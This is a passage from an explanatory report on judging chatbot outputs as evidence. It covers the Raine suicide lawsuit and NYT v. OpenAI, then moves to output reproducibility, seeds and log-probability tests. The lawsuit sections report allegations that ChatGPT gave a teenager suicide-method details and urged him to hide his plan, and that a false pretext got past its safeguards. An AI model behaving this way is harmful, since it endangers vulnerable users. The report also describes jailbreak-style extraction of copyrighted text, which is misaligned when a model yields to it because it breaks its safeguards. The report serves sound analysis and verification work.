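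The family stresses that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did. The ratio is weak evidence of harm on its own, because chatbots tend to write longer messages than their users and a reply that gives a suicide hotline number also mentions suicide. Some of ChatGPT's 1,275 mentions may come from the same replies that OpenAI counts in its defense.

OpenAI's total has the same weakness. According to the complaint, ChatGPT sometimes added crisis resources to a reply that also gave Adam detailed information about a method. Such a reply would count both as a referral to help and as an example of what the family is suing over, so both sides' figures could be accurate. To learn whether the referrals outweighed the harmful material, someone would have to read the replies and grade each one as a whole.

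The filter's scores are better evidence about what OpenAI could have known. If the scores are right, software was flagging more than 20 messages a week by April 2025, up from two or three in December. But a flag marks only the subject of a message, so it does not show whether ChatGPT responded well. The filter could also miss things. The complaint alleges that it gave a 0% risk score to the last image Adam uploaded, on the night he died. Where it presents the scores, the complaint attributes them to OpenAI's systems without explaining whether the lawyers obtained stored results or ran the messages through the filter themselves. A score calculated after Adam's death cannot show that OpenAI had a warning at the time.

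### When the rest of the conversation matters

OpenAI is right that an excerpt can mislead, but its complaint that the family quoted selectively is persuasive only if the missing text would change the meaning of the quoted passages.

Some kinds of surrounding text would change what an excerpt shows. As with the Moltbook posts, a cruel reply is much weaker evidence if the user requested or dictated it. The sentence after the quoted one might also withdraw it, as when a chatbot describes a harmful belief in order to reject it.

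OpenAI's accusation that Adam bypassed safety measures may be an argument of this kind. If he got some answers by giving a false reason for his questions, those answers show that a pretext could defeat ChatGPT's safeguards. That is still a serious failure in a product that teenagers use, but it is different from giving the information to someone who has openly stated a plan. The argument does not obviously help OpenAI with the exchange about his parents, where the quoted messages make his meaning clear.

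Context can also make a reply look worse. A practical answer that is harmless for most people may be dangerous for someone who has described a suicide plan. The complaint alleges that in the final conversation ChatGPT mentioned a date Adam had set for his death. If so, its other replies that night are harder to excuse, because the information from his earlier messages was available to the model when it generated them.

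Even the complete text of that last conversation might not include everything that shaped it, because ChatGPT's memory feature saves details from one chat for use in later ones. According to the complaint, OpenAI turned the feature on by default, Adam left it on, and it had stored his age and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline". A tester who typed his last messages into a new account would be giving the model a different prompt, without those saved details.

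Safe replies on other occasions do not change the meaning of a dangerous one. If ChatGPT told Adam a hundred times to seek help and once to hide his plan from people who might have stopped him, the hundred replies do not undo the one. They refute the claim that ChatGPT never tried to help. They also matter for estimating how often it failed, but even a low failure rate is a poor defense when someone returns to the same subject again and again. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of Adam's 213 mentions of suicide had a 1% chance of getting a dangerous reply, independently of the others. The chance of at least one would be

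$$1-0.99^{213} \approx 88\%$$

This calculation suits real conversations less well than repeated runs of one prompt, because each reply in a conversation becomes part of the context for the next. A bad reply could make later bad replies more likely, and a good one could make them less likely.

The full history matters most for establishing causation. Whether Adam would have died without ChatGPT depends on his earlier suicidal thoughts, the people around him and how he reacted to what he read. An excerpt can't be enough to determine this, and even the full log might not be, since it records only what he typed, uploaded and received.

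### Who holds the full log

OpenAI said that a full reading of the transcripts supported its case, but the public could not read them. The company had filed them under seal, citing the sensitivity of the material, and limited what it quoted in public. Sensitivity is a good reason for restraint in a case about a dead child. Still, OpenAI was asking the public to accept a summary of evidence it had withheld, while criticizing the family for quoting selectively.

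In an update on December 17, 2025, OpenAI wrote that the Raines had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed and that the company would follow the court's decision on the rest. That choice suggests the family did not expect the fuller record to discredit its excerpts.

The Raines could challenge OpenAI's account because they had found the chats on Adam's devices. Some other plaintiffs have no such access. In April 2026, an anonymous woman sued OpenAI, saying that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a judge ordered OpenAI to give his chat logs to her lawyers within days. The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself in 2025, is also suing over his conversations, according to Fortune (2025).

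ChatGPT users can download their data, which according to OpenAI's *Data Export* includes a list of the links they have shared. A download helps a user show what came before and after an excerpt. But in a dispute, the developer may need to confirm it, as with the log of a Moltbook agent. The developer is also the natural source for the system prompt, the exact model version and the filter's original scores. In a lawsuit against the developer, both sides have an interest in how much of this becomes public.

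More of these records may come out as the litigation grows. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The Raines had opposed coordination. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman approved a joint leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August. By December 1 there were 33 cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question was still whether ChatGPT is a product, as the families argue, or a service, as OpenAI argues. If it is a service, the stricter rules of product liability would not apply.

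The newer cases also rely on counts. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026, says that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. Mathias had mentioned a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius, and those words could appear often in a harmless discussion of ancient ethics. The lawsuit also makes a much more serious allegation, that ChatGPT romanticized the deaths of ancient philosophers to a boy who had asked whether he should kill himself. That allegation depends on whole passages that a court can read.

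Thirty-three lawsuits cannot show how often ChatGPT responds dangerously to people who mention suicide, because families sue after the worst outcomes. Complete logs from every plaintiff would have the same problem. Estimating the rate would require a random sample of conversations from people who never sued. Only OpenAI could supply such a sample, and a court has already made it produce one in a copyright case.

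## The New York Times v. OpenAI: searched-for outputs and random samples of logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement on December 27, 2023, for training models on its articles without permission. With its complaint it filed Exhibit J, which contains 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing passages from Times articles, often almost word for word. These outputs had been deliberately searched for. The case later forced OpenAI to hand over a random sample of conversations.

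OpenAI mainly objected that the examples were unrepresentative. In January 2024 it called this kind of copying, known as regurgitation, a "rare bug" (Fortune, 2024), and suggested that the Times had either told the model to regurgitate or picked its examples from many attempts. In a February 2024 motion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit*, OpenAI accused the Times of paying someone to hack its products. It said that the "highly anomalous results" in Exhibit J had taken tens of thousands of attempts, using deceptive prompts that exploited a bug and included portions of the articles. It added that normal people do not use its products this way.

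The Times answered in March 2024 that it had needed only the first few words or sentences of its articles as prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024). Its lead counsel, Ian Crosby, told Axios that the supposed hacking was simply a search for evidence of copying (*OpenAI says NYT "hacked" ChatGPT to produce allegedly infringing results*).

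Both sides therefore accept that the prompts contained some of the articles' text. Prompting a model with part of a text is a standard way to test whether it has memorized the rest. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) describes how researchers give a model the opening of a known passage and check whether it can supply the remainder, which it does more reliably when the opening is longer. The test is fair as long as only the words after the prompt count as output.

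### What 30,000 attempts would show

Nobody has published the real number of attempts. Suppose that there were 30,000 and that 100 of them succeeded.

If the question is whether GPT-4 can reproduce Times articles, the 29,900 failures are irrelevant. This is an existence claim, and one genuine success settles it. The number of attempts would be a good defense only if the model could have matched an article by luck, as GPT-3 could when it had to choose between two answers about cranberry juice. Suppose, very generously, that a model that had never seen an article could guess each next token half the time. The chance of matching at least one run of 100 tokens in 30,000 attempts would still be only about

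$$30{,}000 \times 0.5^{100} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{-26}$$

Deceptive prompts also do not rebut the evidence that GPT-4 memorized the passages, because a lie about why someone wants an article does not give the model the article's text. The outputs would be weaker evidence if the prompt had included the copied words or the model had been reading the article on the web. OpenAI also pointed out that virtually all the passages appear on other public websites. The text may have come from those sites, but GPT-4 must still have memorized it to reproduce it without looking it up.

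OpenAI's objection is a good one when the claim is about how often ordinary users receive copied articles. The success rate of 1 in 300 applies only to the prompts that the Times's consultant chose. Like the error rate in the Oumi audit, it is also an average, so it doesn't show how the successes are spread across articles. GPT-4 might reproduce each of 100 articles once in 300 tries, or it might reproduce 100 articles out of 30,000 every time and the others never. In the second case, anyone who typed the opening of one of those 100 articles would get the text.

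Rerunning the 100 successful prompts could distinguish these cases, if the same model were still available with the same safeguards. In March 2026 OpenAI was still asking the court to make the Times produce the prompts and outputs behind Exhibit J and to let OpenAI question the consultant, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). OpenAI was right to ask, because a list of successes without the failures cannot show how hard the text was to extract.

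That difficulty varies greatly between models. Rijo describes a January 2026 study in which Stanford researchers extracted 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after 258 attempts to get around its safeguards. They extracted 76.8% of the book from Gemini 2.5 Pro without any such attempts, and about 4% from GPT-4.1 after 5,179. The number of attempts helps show how well each system resists extraction. The extracted text is still a copy however many attempts it took, but the attempts are a poor guide to what people receive when they aren't trying to extract a book.

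### From 120 million conversations to 20 million

Only OpenAI had the records needed to measure ordinary use. According to its page *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the Times initially demanded 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025. The Times and the other news publishers that had joined the case later asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million (Brodkin, 2025, *OpenAI slams court order*). OpenAI drew the 20 million at random from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024.

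OpenAI then objected to handing over the full sample because each log was a complete conversation. In *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI described an alternative that the publishers had rejected. OpenAI would have searched the sample for chats that might contain Times text and given the publishers only those, along with general data on how people used ChatGPT.

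In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full conversations, and in December she declined to reconsider. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders in January 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* reports that Wang considered the logs relevant both to infringement and to OpenAI's claim that the Times had manipulated evidence. OpenAI had itself raised the issue of ordinary use when it told the court how "normal people" use its products.

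### Conversations without copied text

Search hits alone cannot show how often copying happens, because calculating a rate also requires the total number of conversations. OpenAI's expert eventually found 24 verbatim copies in the sample of 20 million conversations, a rate of about 1 in 830,000. The same number of copies in 100 conversations would be a very high rate.

OpenAI could have supplied the crudest denominator, the total number of conversations, by stating the size of the sample. But the publishers might reasonably want the rate among conversations about the news, since most people who ask ChatGPT for a recipe or help with code will never receive a news article. If 200,000 of the 20 million conversations were about the news, for example, and all 24 copies came from those, the rate would be about 1 in 8,300. The sample also mixes different models, so a rate for GPT-4, the model in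 Exhibit J, would require counting the GPT-4 conversations. Calculating either rate requires information about the rest of the sample as well as the hits.

The publishers also needed the conversations that the search rejected, to check whether it had missed any copied articles. A program that looks for long exact matches will miss an article in which the model has changed every tenth word. Such misses might be as rare as one in a million conversations, so reading a few thousand of the rejected ones would be unlikely to reveal the problem. The publishers needed to run their own software over all the logs.

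### Logs from before the filter

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to block regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Whitford and Rubenfeld describe the logs as anonymous and "recently discovered" in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026).

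The date matters because a filter can stop copied text from reaching the user without making the model less likely to generate it. Later logs can be used to measure what people receive from the filtered product, but they are poor evidence of what the model has memorized or what people received in 2023. Failing to reproduce the Exhibit J outputs today would not cast doubt on them, as with the AI Overviews that Google removed.

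The publishers allege that OpenAI added a filter soon after they sued, according to a Ukrainian-language report by Сизов (2026), *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*. If so, the random sample includes conversations from both before and after the filter. If a quarter of the 20 million conversations came before it and included all 24 copies, the overall rate of 1 in 830,000 would combine a rate of about 1 in 210,000 before the filter with a rate of zero in the later logs.

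### Privacy and its safeguards

OpenAI objected to producing whole conversations, arguing that nearly all of them had nothing to do with the Times. People tell ChatGPT about their health, their families and their work, and the users in the sample had not agreed to let a newspaper's lawyers read their chats. In a letter to Wang, quoted by Willison (2025), the company compared the order to letting someone who sues Google dig through the emails of tens of millions of Gmail users.

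This objection is serious, and the usual remedy of handing over only relevant records would defeat the purpose of a random sample. The court relied on safeguards instead. OpenAI removed or masked names, passwords and other identifying details. A protective order restricted use of the data, and only the publishers' outside lawyers and technical consultants could see it, under controls designed to stop them from copying irrelevant conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that Wang found OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk under these conditions. Some risk surely remained, since a long personal conversation can identify its author without giving a name. A neutral expert who ran both sides' searches and released only counts and matching passages would have exposed less of users' conversations.

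Masking can also interfere with the measurement. News articles contain many names, and replacing each one with a blank breaks a copied passage into shorter pieces. A 43-word copy with two names masked may no longer contain a 20-word match. According to Сизов, the publishers allege that the sample OpenAI delivered in December 2025 had so many redactions that the court called it unusable. If the experts searched a heavily masked version, they could have missed some copies.

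### What the experts found

If a search of the 20 million sampled conversations found no copied text, the rule of three would put the rate of conversations with copied text below about 3 in 20 million, with 95% confidence. Among 10 billion conversations, up to about 1,500 could still contain copied text. Ten billion is a reasonable figure, since Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551*, quotes a discussion at a hearing of the "many, many billions of conversations" that OpenAI retained.

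In September 2026, both sides and Microsoft asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The table gives the figures that OpenAI and Microsoft reported, as described in PPC Land and, for Microsoft's chatbot Copilot, in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

| Material | How the experts or parties chose it | Result |
|---|---|---|
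| 20 million ChatGPT conversations | At random | 24 verbatim copies, according to OpenAI's expert |
| 108 million ChatGPT conversations | Apparently the random sample plus the 88 million older logs | 68 alleged copies in the two sides' initial expert reports |
| Over 68,000 outputs | Prompts about 710 randomly selected articles or other works | No copies |
| Over 9,400 prompts | Adversarial prompts aimed at 19 works | An average of 2.3% of each work |
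| Over 250 million prompts | Adversarial prompts by the publishers' experts | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works, averaging under 4.4% of each |
| 8.2 million Copilot conversations | Mentions of the publishers' websites | 59,545 with at least 16 words in common with news text |

The random sample supports OpenAI's claim that verbatim copying is rare in ordinary ChatGPT use. The longest passages the experts found were 29 and 43 words, far shorter than the long passages in Exhibit J. The sample's 24 hits give a 95% interval for the rate of about 1 in 1.3 million to 1 in 560,000 conversations. At that rate, 10 billion conversations would contain roughly 7,700 to 17,900 copies, so the publishers can also be right that copying has happened thousands of times.

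OpenAI also stressed that the publishers' experts got similar or lower rates, from 0.00011% for the Times and the Daily News group to 0.000002% for The Intercept. These rates can't all come from the same 20 million conversations, because a single hit in 20 million is 0.000005%, more than twice The Intercept's figure. Two hits in 108 million would roughly match it. The experts may also have defined a copy differently, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

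The Intercept's figure also shows how the publishers were affected by the cut in the sample from 120 million conversations to 20 million. For the Times, the smaller sample was enough to establish that copying happens and roughly how often. But if an outlet's text appears in 1 in 50 million conversations, a sample of 20 million has a 33% chance of including at least one example, compared with 91% for a sample of 120 million.

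The older logs don't seem to have contained much more copying than the random sample. If OpenAI's 24 hits are among the 68, at most 44 came from the other 88 million conversations, a rate of 1 in 2 million. That is less than half the rate in the random sample, which is surprising for logs from before the filter. This may be because the older conversations differed in some other way, such as which models people were using. Knowing how OpenAI collected them would help.

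### Rare outputs and large archives

OpenAI's test of 710 works is useful because the company selected them at random, not for being easy or hard to reproduce. But the 68,000 outputs are not 68,000 independent pieces of evidence about the publishers' archives, since there were about 96 for each work. If 96 outputs are enough to reveal whether ordinary prompts can elicit a given work, the rule of three should be applied to the 710 works. Since the test elicited none of them, the share of works that can be elicited this way is below about 0.42%. The publishers are suing over 10.8 million works, so the result is consistent with ordinary prompts being able to elicit up to about 46,000 of them.

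The publishers' adversarial tests used 250 million prompts, and OpenAI presents the result, "fewer than 2.6%" of 10.8 million works, as a low figure. It is low for that many prompts, but it could still mean up to about 280,000 works. Even if the true number is well below that, the tests leave little doubt that OpenAI's models can reproduce parts of many articles. They are very weak evidence about what a ChatGPT user would see, because they used unreleased models and settings available only to developers.

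The Copilot rate of 0.73% of conversations is not comparable with the rate in the random ChatGPT sample, although it is about 6,000 times higher. The Copilot conversations had been selected because they mentioned the publishers' websites, and a match of 16 words counted, which could be a properly attributed quotation. Copilot was also drawing on news text that it had retrieved, so it could produce a match without having memorized anything.

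Microsoft argues that a low rate in conversations selected this way strengthens its case, because copying should be more common there than elsewhere. If the selection worked as intended, this is a reasonable argument about the overall rate. But the rate in the selected conversations may be more relevant to someone who asks Copilot about a Times article, and nearly 60,000 matches is a sizable number.

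Retrieved text can also complicate the ChatGPT figures. OpenAI added web browsing in 2023, and a copied passage looks the same to a reader whether the model memorized it or had just fetched the page. An examiner with the full session log can usually tell which happened. The difference also matters legally. The Wikimedia Foundation, which supports neither side, told the court that training was probably fair use (a legal exception that permits some copying), but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

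### Missing logs

A random sample of the surviving conversations may not represent all conversations, because ChatGPT users can delete their chats, and someone who has used ChatGPT to get around a paywall may be more likely to do so. In May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve logs that it would otherwise delete, after the publishers argued that the number of deleted conversations was significant. OpenAI later regained the right to delete such logs. A larger sample could not include chats deleted before the order.

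How much this matters depends on how many conversations are missing and how often they contained copied text. If a tenth of all conversations were missing and contained copied text at the same rate as the rest, the estimate would be unaffected. If the missing tenth contained it ten times as often, the true rate would be 1.9 times the measured one, or about 1 in 440,000 instead of 1 in 830,000, which is still rare. Copying could have been common only if the deletions were extremely selective for conversations that contained it.

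In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). They accuse it of deleting conversation logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content, Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports. They also allege that OpenAI replaced millions of logs in the sample they had requested, Сизов reports. Replacing the logs that contained copied text would ruin the estimate, while replacing logs at random would do it little harm. The publishers would therefore need to show how OpenAI chose which logs to replace, and the best evidence would be a record of the original random selection.

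### The case in late 2026

As of the latest reports, from early November 2026, Stein had not ruled on summary judgment. In September, Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reported that he was expected to decide within months whether all or part of the case should go to trial in 2027. The claims about ChatGPT's outputs may take longer, because the publishers sought judgment on outputs against Microsoft alone. They considered the issue premature against OpenAI until the court had decided on sanctions.

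In a brief of October 23, summarized in PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI cited the 24 copies found in 20 million logged conversations while arguing that training on articles was transformative, meaning that it served a new purpose. The low rate supports the argument that people don't use ChatGPT as a free copy of the newspaper. It can't show whether OpenAI was entitled to copy the articles for training, because OpenAI made those copies whether or not ChatGPT later repeated any of the text. It also doesn't address the publishers' complaint that a chatbot can replace a news article by summarizing it, because a search for verbatim text would not detect summaries.

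## Repeating a prompt at temperature zero

The outputs in Exhibit J would be easy to check if the same prompt always produced the same text. Temperature zero should guarantee this, because it removes the random draw. In September 2025, Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested this on Qwen3-235B, a model whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) anyone can download. They sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time.

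The 1,000 runs produced 80 different completions. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of the city. Anyone who refused to believe a screenshot until they had reproduced its exact wording would have rejected most of these genuine completions.

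Sometimes the answer itself changes. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a model 1,319 grade-school math problems at temperature zero and changed only how busy the server was. The model's answer changed on 33 of them, or 2.5%.

### Why the arithmetic changes

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it first gets 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. Real hardware keeps more digits but has the same problem. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, while subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding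 0.1 gives 0.1.

A model's scores come from enormous numbers of such additions. Thinking Machines Lab mostly rejects the common explanation that their order is random because a graphics processor (GPU) divides the work among many cores and adds up the results in whatever order the cores finish. Some GPU programs add numbers this way, but the computation that produces a model's scores typically uses none of them. Multiplying the same two large matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gives exactly the same result every time. If a server received exactly the same set of requests twice, it would produce the same outputs.

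In practice the set of requests keeps changing. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. With a large batch, there are enough separate sums for every core to compute whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits a long sum among several cores and then adds their subtotals. This changes the order of the additions, as in the example with 1,230, and the scores shift slightly.

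The shift usually doesn't change which token is chosen, because the most likely one is far enough ahead. When two tokens are almost tied, it can change the choice, and the two completions then diverge. Other users' requests can therefore change an answer even though none of their text is included with the user's prompt.

Rounding could change which phrase Qwen3-235B wrote at temperature zero only because the two phrases had nearly equal scores. With random sampling at an ordinary temperature, the rarer phrase could therefore appear in almost half of the runs, rather than in 8 of 1,000. As with GPT-3, results at temperature zero can be a poor guide to other settings.

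### Making the runs identical

Thinking Machines Lab solved the problem by rewriting the GPU programs, known as kernels, to add each request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Such kernels are batch-invariant. *CoRun* (2026) defines batch invariance as a request getting the same output regardless of its position in the batch and which other requests are in it.

The hardest part was attention, the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens. Given 1,000 earlier tokens, ordinary software works out how many cores it needs and divides the tokens evenly, for instance into four groups of 250, but the number of groups may change with the load. The batch-invariant version fixes the group size, so it always makes three groups of 256 and one of 232. With the new kernels, all 1,000 completions about Feynman were identical.

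Deterministic inference was also slower. On the smaller Qwen3 8B, 1,000 short completions took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention. *LLM-42* (2026) points out that on shared servers, a single request that needs determinism can force its whole batch through the slower kernels, which cut the server's output per second by 56% in one test. It suggests that these slowdowns may be why people mostly use deterministic inference for debugging and verification.

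The slowdown from making outputs reproducible has since shrunk a lot. Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running models, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Their own system, Detent, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. It keeps most of the fast kernels and prevents the software from choosing among them according to the batch. *CoRun* instead pads batches to a repeatable shape. Xin and colleagues tested two open models on four GPUs, not a service with millions of users, but their results suggest that speed is no longer a strong reason for a provider not to offer a reproducible mode.

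### What a shared seed fixes

Xin and colleagues write a model's output as

$$y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $s$ the seed, $M$ the model's code and weights, $D$ the deployment (such as the serving software and type of GPU), $T$ the settings that Detent holds constant, and $B$ the state of the batch. Batch-invariant kernels remove the effect of $B$. Sharing a seed fixes only $s$. To repeat an output exactly, a tester also needs the same model on the same kind of system, and $x$ has to include all the hidden context.

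A seed also can't prevent rounding differences from changing a token. Most modern serving programs pick each token by adding random noise to every score and taking the highest total. The seed fixes the noise but not the rounding, which can still change which of two nearly equal totals is higher, as it can with scores at temperature zero.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, measured how often this happens. They generated text on one system, then used the same seed on another to predict each token from the text before it. Over 98% of the tokens matched. A real rerun is less forgiving, since one mismatch changes the input for everything after it. If each token had a 98% chance of matching, independently of the others, a 75-token message like the one Gemini sent to Vidhay Reddy would come out the same with probability

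$$0.98^{75} \approx 22\%$$

and a 300-token message would do so about 0.2% of the time. Someone who controls everything in the formula can do much better. Xin and colleagues repeated seeded runs of models as large as Llama 3.1 70B exactly, even though the batches were different.

A model with the same name can behave differently depending on which company hosts it. Karvonen and colleagues cite an evaluation of companies that host Kimi K2, an open model. On some hosts, the model's tool use was only 61–72% similar to that of a reference version. A tester who tries to replicate a failure through a different host may therefore be testing a system that behaves quite differently.

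### What providers offered in late 2026

Some of the largest providers were offering less support for exact repetition. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, marks both the seed and the fingerprint as deprecated. In a Microsoft demonstration, three requests for a story all use seed 42, yet two of the stories reach the same sentence about a tiny point of light and then continue differently. LangChain, which makes software for connecting programs to language models, describes the seed for Google's models as a best effort and says that its value is random by default. Someone who came across a failure without setting a seed would therefore not know which one to share.

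Pramana, a tool that sends prompts to several companies' models, reports that Anthropic's interface accepts a seed but silently ignores it. This may be wrong, because Pramana also states that OpenAI's outputs are identical whenever the seed and fingerprint match, a claim Microsoft contradicts. Cohere makes the strongest promise, that consecutive requests with the same seed will produce the same tokens, but warns that model updates may invalidate the seed.

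| Provider | Seed | Version identifier |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Deprecated, best effort | Dated names for some models, deprecated fingerprint |
| Microsoft | Best effort | Fingerprint |
| Google | Best effort | Model name |
| Anthropic | Apparently ignored | Model name |
| Cohere | Same tokens until the model changes | Dated model name |

The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang are useful mainly to people who run open models themselves.

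Some model names do not identify a fixed version. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company pointed the name "chat-latest" at a new model on November 24, 2026, and will keep updating it. A dated name is better evidence of which version produced an output, although developers retire dated versions too.

A routing company can hide from testers that a model's temperature is fixed. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that the company ignores the temperature setting for Claude Sonnet 5, and OpenRouter does the same for Claude Opus 4.7. A tester who requests temperature zero gets a normal answer instead of an error message and may report it as a temperature-zero result.

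In newer models, the hidden context also includes the model's own thinking. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that developers cannot turn off the model's ability to think before it answers, and that the interface leaves out the text of this thinking by default. A record of the visible conversation therefore lacks some of what shaped the answer. If a tester switches models mid-conversation, the interface may also drop the earlier thinking without an error, so the new model does not receive the same context as the original model.

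### Scoring a claimed output

Even if nobody can reproduce an output exactly, someone with the weights and the full prompt can calculate how probable it was. They feed the model the prompt followed by the claimed reply. In a single pass, the model computes the probability of each token in the reply, given everything before it. The probability of the whole reply is the product

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

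where $y_t$ is the reply's $t$-th token and $n$ is its length.

This number means little on its own, because every long text is improbable. If each token in a 75-token reply had a probability of one half, the whole reply would have a probability of about $2.6 \times 10^{-23}$. A tester therefore averages the tokens' log probabilities and compares the result with the average for replies that the model is known to have generated in the same setup. A message that a person made up often contains words the model would have been much less likely to choose.

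A single token can cast serious doubt on a claimed reply, because software often discards unlikely tokens before sampling. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, allowed only the 50 most likely tokens at each step. If a reply contains a token that ranks 5,000th, a model with that restriction could not have produced it from that prompt.

A genuine reply can also fail the test. A hidden instruction can make a strange word likely, so a tester who lacks it will calculate the wrong probabilities. The serving software may also have had a bug. Karvonen and colleagues mention one at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and kept Claude from choosing the most likely tokens, so it sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts. An authentic screenshot of such an answer would look fake to anyone who scored it with software that didn't have the bug.

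### How accurate the tests are

Karvonen and colleagues designed a more precise test for when the seed is known. The tester recomputes the scores, adds the same noise as the provider and finds the token with the highest total. If the provider claims a different token, the tester measures how far that token's total falls below the highest. If the highest total is 12.40, rounding could easily explain a claimed token with a total of 12.38 but is very unlikely to explain one with 7.1.

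The test is meant to catch a provider that secretly runs something other than the advertised model, such as a cheaper copy with its weights rounded to 4 bits. It was tried on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens from each of nine setups. Within 300 tokens, it could distinguish the 4-bit copy from the original with an AUC above 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while allowing false alarms in at most 1% of cases.

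Smaller changes took more tokens to detect. Detecting that the model's intermediate results were stored less precisely typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. With Qwen3 30B, when the honest comparison runs came from several types of GPU, the basic version of the test could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0.

Without the seed, the tester must use the average probability of the tokens. This test needs about 5 to 10 times as many samples to detect some changes, including the rounding of weights, and it is easy to defeat. When Karvonen and colleagues adjusted an altered model's temperature until its average matched the original's, the test based on averages did little better than guessing, while the test using the seed still worked.

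These error rates are for large batches of text, not for a single screenshot. After minor alterations to a model, over 95% of its tokens often still matched the original's. In a 75-token reply, a 5% mismatch rate would produce about four mismatches and a 2% rate one or two, so chance could easily hide the difference. The test would probably be better at detecting a message typed by a person, but Karvonen and colleagues did not try it on such forgeries.

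### Closed models and plausible fakes

All of these tests require the weights. For ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, only the developer can run them, or an expert who gets access from the developer or a court. OpenAI's interface can return probabilities, but only for the tokens the model generates and up to 20 alternatives to each, so an outsider cannot use it to calculate the probability of a reply copied from a screenshot.

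An outsider may still be able to learn from a single run how likely the reply was to begin differently. In an example from OpenAI, GPT-6 Sol answers a greeting with "Hello", which had a probability of about 73%, while "Hi" had about 27%. If a failure depends entirely on whether the first word is "walk" or "drive", these probabilities could save a tester many reruns. For later tokens, the comparison works only as long as the new answer keeps matching the screenshot.

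A developer that is party to a dispute controls the test and has an interest in its result. It normally also has the session log, which is more direct evidence than a probability. The seeded test could be useful for checking the log. If the developer had stored the seed with each output, an independent expert with access to the weights would have a good chance of noticing a rewritten reply.

Cryptography could in principle let a developer prove which model produced an output without revealing the weights. But Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,646 seconds to prove each token from Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. At that speed, proving a 75-token message would take about 55 hours.

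A high probability does not prove that a model produced a reply. In the car-wash example with an 88/12 split, a forger could change "walk" to "drive" and adjust the explanation, and the result would look like one of the 12 answers in 100 that recommend driving. Karvonen and colleagues make a similar point about tests that compare records of a model's internal calculations. Their version needs only two tokens to detect weights rounded to 4 bits, but a dishonest provider could write any text, run it through the model and submit the matching record. The record would show that the model had processed the text, but not that it had generated it.

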